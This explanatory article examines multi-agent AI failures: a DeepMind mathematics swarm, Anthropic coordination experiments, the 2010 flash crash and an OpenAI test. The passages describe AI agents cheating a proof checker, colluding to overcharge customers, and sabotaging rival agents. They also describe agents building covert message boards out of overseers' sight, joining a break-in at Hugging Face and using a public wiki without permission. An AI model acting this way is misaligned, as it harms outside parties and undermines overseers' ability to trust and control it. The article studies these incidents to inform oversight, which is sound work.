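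So the run has elements of both faulty members and interaction failures. Prover-theta broke an explicit rule, and a supervisor would have been right to call it faulty. But the library and the scoring, which worked as the researchers had designed them, turned one agent's cheating into a race.

### Complaints that nobody read

Nobody had asked the 24 objectors to police the swarm. One of them, prover-beta, examined the library, worked out why the proofs made no sense and privately warned three other agents. It also filed bug reports demanding disqualifications, and wrote in its journal that it would stop proving until the organisers restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw in a test file, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left the run. According to its post, no problems were left by then.

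Several objectors and two agents that had cheated suggested repairs to the checker. They sent their reports to a feedback line that they believed went directly to the organisers, but the researchers didn't read it until the run was over. This probably did harm beyond the lack of replies, because an agent that thinks it has told the people in charge has less reason to try anything else.

The false proofs arrived at an average of one every 48 seconds. At that pace, if a reader had stopped the run ten minutes after prover-theta's discovery, about 13 would have got through instead of 34. This is a rough estimate, because the cheating may have started slowly, and it assumes that a useful complaint would have arrived in time.

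A supervisor could also have spotted the problem without any complaints, by monitoring the swarm's overall solve rate. The swarm had been solving about 39 conjectures an hour, and after the discovery the rate rose to about 76. It should have fallen, since a swarm usually solves the easy problems early and what remained presumably included the unsolved ones. A simple program could raise an alarm when the solve rate rises as the work gets harder. It could be written without knowing about the flaw, but a real breakthrough would also trigger it, so somebody would still have to look at the proofs.

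It is unclear how many agents would object in a working swarm. One objector, prover-phi, demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of credit and reopen the conjectures, but it also guessed that the whole thing was a test of the agents' conduct. The Next Web says the guess was correct, although it also reports that the researchers had set out to study collaboration. Even if the guess was wrong, fewer agents may object in ordinary work if they do so partly because they suspect a test. The Next Web does report that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

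### The argument for self-government

DeepMind's researchers argue that writing a better checker isn't the answer, because patching flaws becomes a contest in which the cheats are faster and more persistent. They prefer to treat the library as a commons, following Elinor Ostrom. Hardin wanted a binding rule to protect his pasture, whereas Ostrom studied how the users of a shared resource can make and enforce the rules themselves. For agents, the researchers propose a say in the rules and "graduated sanctioning", meaning penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences.

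They also want the agents to keep their communication channels. The channels that spread the trick also let objectors find the false proofs and warn others. Agents without a legitimate channel may build a hidden one, as OpenAI's agents did on a German wiki. The DeepMind paper, quoted at length in The Indian Express, therefore recommends giving agents channels that are attractive to use and people can monitor.

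A pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers some support for this. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each had to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Removing the channel made the coordination harder to observe but didn't end it. But the game is also a warning about letting agents govern themselves, because the agents that could talk agreed to overcharge their customers.

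The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication in the DeepMind swarm wouldn't have prevented the cheating. That is true of prover-theta, which found the flaw on its own. It is much less convincing for the agents that learned the trick from the library, because without the library each would have had to discover it independently or hear of it in a message. It would be useful to compare this swarm with one whose library held back new proofs until a second checker had passed them, but whose public board stayed open. The trade-off is that an auditor has to see a false proof to recognise it, and learns the trick by seeing it.

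The objectors in the run had no means of disputing a claim, withdrawing a proof or penalising anyone. Clark quotes the researchers as blaming the failure on this lack of tools and on the unread feedback line. That diagnosis is reasonable, but sanctions might not have stopped the spread. Objectors outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14 over the whole run, but a sanction that needed a majority of all 100 agents would have required 27 more votes, from agents that hadn't noticed anything wrong. Fewer agents can have known about the cheating in the first minutes, when a sanction would have done the most good.

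Small initial penalties also suit a slower group. The 14 agents that cheated claimed 34 conjectures, about 2.4 each on average. If each claimed at least one, a rule that gave only a warning for a first offence would have let through 14 false proofs. Withdrawing each false proof at once would matter more than punishing the agent that submitted it.

Voting can also fail when the important facts are spread across agents. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts favouring the better one were split among them, so each agent knew something the others didn't. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups using the model Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups using the other models did so only 17 to 36 per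 cent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An objector like prover-beta also starts with a decisive fact that no other agent has.

An agent that believes such warnings more readily will heed more whistleblowers, but it will also be deceived by more liars. In a related test, an agent had to make decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which lied about things that mattered. The agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions, though nobody had told it to expect any. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while that of the weakest models fell to about 62 per cent. Anthropic points out that human institutions use reputations, courts and the memory of colleagues to decide whom to believe, and that agents so far have few equivalents.

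In the DeepMind paper's run, many agents were willing to enforce a rule without being told to, which is encouraging and was not obvious beforehand. They didn't stop the spread, and it is unclear whether they would have with better tools. The Indian Express summarises the paper as suggesting that self-governing swarms may be less likely to behave unexpectedly, but the run can't support that much because the swarm had no working system of self-government to test.

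### Working without a chain of command

In other experiments, Anthropic studied how groups of its Claude models coordinate without a clear hierarchy. How they coordinated depended a good deal on the kind of work.

In one test, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had the same instructions and its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate "arbiter" agent decided which were new and valid. Using Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens (fragments of text produced by a model). Agents that worked independently, each on its own section of code, found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens.

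The swarm therefore found about three times as many flaws per token, but this overstates its advantage, because about half its finds lay outside the core code to which Anthropic had restricted the independent agents. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so an operator could sensibly use them together. The swarm's agents also built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although nobody had assigned them to.

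In this kind of work, an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil what the others have found. It is parallel work in Bjerknes and Winfield's sense. James Zou of Stanford University said in Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* that in many settings current agents don't work very well as a team. Anthropic found much the same on work whose parts had to fit together.

In one study, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some swarms were told only to form teams and cooperate. Others also got a list of teams to form, such as programming, art direction and play testing. In a third version, one agent was the "CEO" and the rest were told to take assignments from it. The instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces, and they didn't run at a speed people could play.

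This result is discouraging for hierarchy, but it is a weak test. The CEO's authority came from a prompt, and Anthropic mentions no power to block another agent's changes or remove an agent. Anthropic's coordination figures also don't separate the CEO's swarms from the others. The CEO ran on the same model as the agents it managed. Anthropic says its models have poor taste in games, so a manager with the same taste is unlikely to notice what is wrong.

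The choice of model mattered more. Swarms of 80 agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), respectively, but merged few of them into the code. The changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. The share merged fell steeply as these swarms grew, as you would expect if conflicts arise between pairs of agents, since a swarm of 80 has about 70 times as many pairs as a swarm of ten.

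In the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview swarms, agents merged most of their changes, largely because they avoided each other's files. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on, so few changes conflicted. Only the Sonnet 5 swarm merged a high share of its changes while also sharing a fair amount of work. A supervisor that measured progress by merged changes would have rated all three swarms highly, even though the game remained unplayable.

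### Everyone has the same idea

Copies of a model also waste effort by making the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment chose the same name for their branch of the code. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to build something impressive on its own, more than half chose one of two projects, a program that renders images by tracing light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

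Duplicated projects waste time and computing power but do little other harm. The same behaviour is more serious when agents share a scarce resource. In another test, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up small programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or roughly 20,500 requests per accepted job.

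At that rate, a single program would take about 22 hours to make 2.4 million requests, and ten programs would take a little over two. As with the shared network link, each agent had a sensible reason to add to the load, so replacing the busiest one would not have helped. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but admits that its success would depend on how willing they are to cooperate. A server limit of one request per agent per second would be more dependable. It would cut a program's traffic by about 97 per cent whether or not the agents cooperated, but it couldn't give priority to the most urgent job.

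### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic based another experiment on something it had observed in real use. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic observed 120 four-hour episodes per model.

With every model tested, agents quickly assumed that other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage those agents. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's. One agent using Opus 4.6 planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's during health checks. A supervisor that relied on those checks, as the ANTS rulers relied on heartbeats, would have seen a healthy program and credited it to the wrong agent.

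Whoever gave the three agents incompatible orders made the original mistake, and any replacement would have inherited it. A supervisor responsible for all three could have seen the conflict immediately by comparing their instructions.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of episodes, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then relented. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to intervene. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

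This is better evidence for self-government than the mathematics swarm provides, because the agents resolved their dispute, though sometimes on odd terms. In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see whose version of the program performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would appear neutral but still favour Rust. The losers accepted the result gracefully and gave up the work their users had asked for, although no user had agreed to the contest. Asking a person was slower, but it left the decision with someone entitled to make it.

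### Limits that hold without agreement

The agents on that server had enough control to lock one another out. Hugging Face tried to prevent similar damage in a collaboration it ran by setting up the shared workspace so that no agent could delete all the others' work, either deliberately or by accident. Over six days, more than 100 agents from around the world exchanged over 1,300 messages, submitted almost 500 solutions and improved the target measure fivefold. We can't tell from this improvement how much the limit contributed, but it blocks such a deletion whether an agent is malicious, confused or obeying a bad order, so nobody has to decide which.

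DeepMind's ban on cheating, by contrast, was a sentence in a prompt. Agents could compare it with what happened to their peers, and some decided that it had no force. The checker was a fixed limit, but the episode began when an agent got past it. The rule that closed each conjecture worked perfectly, but it made matters worse. If the platform had kept each conjecture open until a second, independent checker confirmed the proof, honest agents would have had less reason to panic, though some effort would have been duplicated. Fixed limits therefore suit harms that a designer can describe exactly, such as deleting files or flooding a queue. They are much less useful for judging whether a proof was obtained honestly or a game is worth playing.

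Peers can make such judgements, and in the mathematics swarm they found the false proofs before the organisers knew about them. But peers may also have reasons to do each other favours. Suppose that a server accepts a change only after another agent approves it, and that each agent earns credit for every accepted change. Two agents could then save time by approving each other's changes unread. The records would show an approval for every change, even though the review would be worthless. This example is invented, but the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game reached a comparable bargain in only three rounds.

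A supervisor that earns nothing from accepted work has no reason to join that bargain, which is one advantage of the arbiter in Anthropic's search for security flaws. Unlike the CEO in the game experiment, the arbiter also had the final say on every finding and decided a question with a definite answer, whether a flaw was new and valid. But it ruled on findings one at a time, so it would not have noticed if all 45 agents had neglected the same part of the code.

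## Collective failures in live systems

The swarms in those studies damaged little beyond their own results. In a live market or on another company's servers, a collective failure harms outsiders, and someone usually has to stop it before anyone knows the cause.

### The flash crash and the five-second pause

US share prices briefly collapsed in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together and published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

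US regulators traced the plunge of 6 May 2010 to an investment firm that set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The firm's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

Fast traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon tried to sell them. They found few other buyers, so they sold largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's total, but together ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading counted as volume, so the investment firm's program sold faster.

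According to the findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010), the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the minutes before 2:45 p.m. Over the same period, investors who meant to reduce their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and those who meant to add to theirs bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard exists to prevent a sudden rush of sales at prices outside a set range (IFM, 2011). During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't carry any out. The pause began just as the contract reached its lowest price of the day. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

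The safeguard stopped all trading for five seconds, which interrupted the loop between trading volume and sales and gave buyers time to place orders. It did this without removing any trader or correcting any program. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original seller's program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. The exchange needed a measure of the whole market and the authority to stop everyone, but it didn't need to know who had started the fall. Replacing one fast trader with a fresh copy would not have helped, because the copy would have passed contracts on in the same way.

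The pause's effect isn't certain, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without it. But the timing is good evidence that it helped, and according to FIA, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal afterwards. A pause like this works only if there are buyers who think the price has fallen too far. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short if important news were driving the fall.

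The pause also covered only the E-mini market, because the exchange's safeguard had no authority over the share markets connected to it. Individual shares kept trading, and a second shortage of buyers began in them at about 2:45. Over the next quarter of an hour, traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments before. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

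### The dispute over who caused it

Critics blamed the fast traders as well as the original seller. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded that the fast traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by insisting on trading immediately, ahead of slower participants. The paper also found, using records of individual trades from that day and the three days before, that the fast traders' pattern of trading didn't change when prices fell. A supervisor that compared each fast trader with its own past behaviour would therefore have had little reason to suspect anything.

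The regulators' staff had found no market manipulation. In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel, to move the price. They said this had contributed to the imbalance on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders. How much his orders contributed to the crash remains in dispute. If they contributed a lot, the group did have a faulty member, and removing him earlier would have helped. The effect of the pause didn't depend on his role, because it stopped honest and dishonest orders alike.

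### Isolated agents form a group

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It gave each agent a target and intended each to work alone, without internet access. But many of the agents found one another, and hundreds of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

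Some of the tasks were impossible, which neither OpenAI nor the test's designers had intended. Agents stuck on these tasks searched for another way to pass and discovered that they could leave messages in an internal store of software packages. Late on 8 July, one agent left a message there asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

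The attack grew out of the agents' mistaken belief that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents had worked out the expected answers within hours, but then spent days trying to get round the supposed check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked. An agent could have discovered the mistake by submitting its answer, but submitting ended its run, so it normally couldn't tell the others what had happened.

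### A manager that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task joined the board. Its much larger budget allowed it to work longer, so the first agent sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The second agent decided that too many agents were duplicating one another's work and began assigning jobs.

The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. The coordinator also appointed recruiters to find volunteers for risky experiments.

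Nobody had given the coordinator any authority, and it had no obvious way to punish a refusal. Its influence seems to have come from its notes, its remaining time and other agents' willingness to take instructions. The agents had a working hierarchy with managers and delegation, but they used it to pursue an aim that OpenAI had forbidden, which shows that a hierarchy can make a group better organised without making its aim safer.

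The group also didn't depend on one leader. The first coordinator played only a minor part in the attack on Hugging Face, where other agents assigned the work. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators couldn't establish why. All eleven agents the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators had ended by then, and activity fell sharply. But so many ordinary members also stopped that the effect of removing only the leaders is unknown. On 13 July, with far fewer agents left, another coordinator was directing work.

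### HOLD, VETO and volunteers

The agents soon needed rules for sharing files and equipment. They began naming an "owner" for each shared item, writing HOLD when others should leave something alone, and announcing risky steps so that anyone could reply VETO.

These conventions sometimes worked well. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. The teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody vetoed the plan. The owner later thanked the teammate.

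In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a more serious step, then treated silence as consent. Agents also overwrote one another's work despite a HOLD. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing important messages with a code that proved who had sent them. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

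Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the rest. One volunteered for a test that might crash it and never reported back. Within ten minutes, others had warned the board not to repeat the test. Another agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. A second agent urged it to keep its word because its own chances were already poor and the result could help hundreds. It appears to have agreed.

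The agent that first proposed a particular kind of experiment was less generous. It prepared its own version, then cancelled it minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high. But Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing anything.

Unlike many agents in the public goods games, these agents contributed readily, and a company outside the group suffered much of the harm. Rewarding each agent for the group's success, a standard remedy for shared-resource problems, would probably have made the harm worse.

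### Why so many joined

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon took part. About 700 agents joined the attack in all, so roughly 200 of them must have been newer to the board. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent first got data out of Hugging Face's systems.

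The rise looks like a threshold cascade, and one agent's reasoning fits that account closely. It recognised that the attack was out of bounds, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But hundreds of similar agents were reading the same news of a breakthrough, and they might have reacted the same way even without seeing others join. The records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

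Interest in the grader was probably a bigger cause than orders from coordinators. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Interest in the grader appeared in 97 cases, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. Silencing the coordinators would still have left most of the agents with a reason to join.

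The 90 per cent figure covers only agents that had already spent hours on a board largely devoted to cheating. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never appeared there. Some may not have needed help, and others may not have found the board, so the figure is weak evidence of how a typical agent would respond to the same invitation.

A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided steps that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines, but continued in other ways. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation. The agent that had proposed the email obeyed.

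Wijk and colleagues searched all the records for agents that thought of alerting a person. They found between three and six, but none alerted anyone. Some said that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead. In DeepMind's mathematics swarm, by contrast, several objectors used the feedback line. A similar channel might have produced more warnings at OpenAI, but the two groups differed in too many ways to be sure.

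### How far to trust the reconstruction

The investigators estimate that they had records of slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, unusually good evidence for an incident of this kind. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. Their agreement with the company excluded several important questions, including how well its safeguards worked and how the behaviour had developed in training.

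The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an act of deception without making clear that it was deceptive.

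The investigation risked missing the same things as the agents it was investigating, as can happen when a supervisor is built on the same model as its workers. The agents had also altered entries in about 7 per cent of the records. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler alterations.

### Alarms before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Its technical report describes agents leaving notes in the package store as early as May, during training. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

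The agents used the store so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and opened a new copy without any of the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents had set up a new board. This is close to a real trial of replacing the store, since the agents still had impossible tasks, the same habits and a shared place to write. OpenAI says the managers responsible for responding to incidents hadn't understood that the message board existed or why it mattered.

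Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, and by the next day it had stopped the tests and disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. These measures, like the trading pause, applied to the whole group, so nobody had to decide which of the 1,200 agents was at fault.

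OpenAI ran the tests without several safeguards it uses in its products, partly to measure what the models could do. It left out the filters that block dangerous requests, the standard instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. The company also monitors some models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had focused this monitoring on internal coding work rather than research tests like this one.

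OpenAI now says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This refers to the expanded system in place when it published the report in August, not to the monitoring it had in July. The company also made this judgement after studying the incident and improving its ability to recognise such behaviour. The report doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

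An earlier alert might not have been enough, since the staff who saw the message board in June let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this new rule may be the more useful change. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

### Cooperation learned in training

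OpenAI hadn't told the agents to build the board, appoint managers or invent vetoes, so the board looks like a clear case of emergence. But the company had trained its models to cooperate by starting helper agents, dividing up work and exchanging information through an official tool. The research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack had further training in persistence and collaboration.

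OpenAI believes agents applied what they learned from this training in situations where it didn't belong. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found their own ways to communicate, and the training then reinforced the habit. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Agents also earned rewards for some solutions they reached by cheating.

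The tasks also pushed agents towards the board. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents that could work for longer were more likely to join the board.

The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company, and the outside investigators had no mandate to test it. If it is right, each agent was already willing to cooperate, and only the particular way they organised themselves emerged from their interaction. Some of that structure may also have come from training, because words like "owner" and "veto" are common in accounts of how people work together.

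The incident also isn't a pure interaction failure. The agents had been told that only the intended method would count, and many recognised that they were breaking the rules. By that standard the agents themselves were faulty, and since nearly all of them ran the same model, their faults had a common cause. Judged by their training rewards, however, some were doing what had worked before.

Safeguards on each agent could therefore have helped, although they would do little about the jammed doorway. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its standard product instructions and software could cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold, and that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it tried. OpenAI was testing its own products, and the results don't show how a group of hundreds would behave if a few agents got past the safeguards.

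### Strangers on a wiki

Between 24 May and 2 July 2026, agents from another OpenAI test wrote thousands of pages on a publicly editable wiki for German-speaking software developers. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, studied the episode from outside, using 14,591 saved edits and the wiki's request log. He estimates that the edits came from about 876 separate test runs, though other methods gave estimates from 800 to 1,400.

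The agents were answering timed research questions. Those working on the same questions started up to 16 hours apart, so early agents could leave information for later ones. Within a day, the agents were using common report formats. Four naming proposals failed within hours, while the format that caught on used details that every agent had in its own instructions. This suggests that near-identical agents can agree on a convention without a leader when they all start with the same information. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, coordinators assigned much of the work.

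It is harder to say whether the agents learned the format from one another. Among new agents that used a common marker, 40.2 per cent had previously requested pages containing it, compared with 31.7 per cent of those that didn't use it. Lütje first took this as a sign that the format was spreading by example, but withdrew the claim because agents already inclined to coordinate may also have been more likely to open such pages.

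The cooperation may not have helped the agents. In the 510 groups of related runs where Lütje could follow some trace of progress, he found no reliable link between coordinating more and getting further. He could have missed a real benefit, because he had no record of which answers were correct and too few cases in which an agent had clearly received an answer in advance. The load on the wiki is easier to see. Over four months, it logged about 2.66 million requests for content and 1.58 million searches.

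Agents wrote about the end of their own runs in 537 edits, but did not discuss in any of them whether they had permission to use the wiki. Some may have considered the question privately, as agents did before joining the attack on Hugging Face, but the wiki contains only what they posted.
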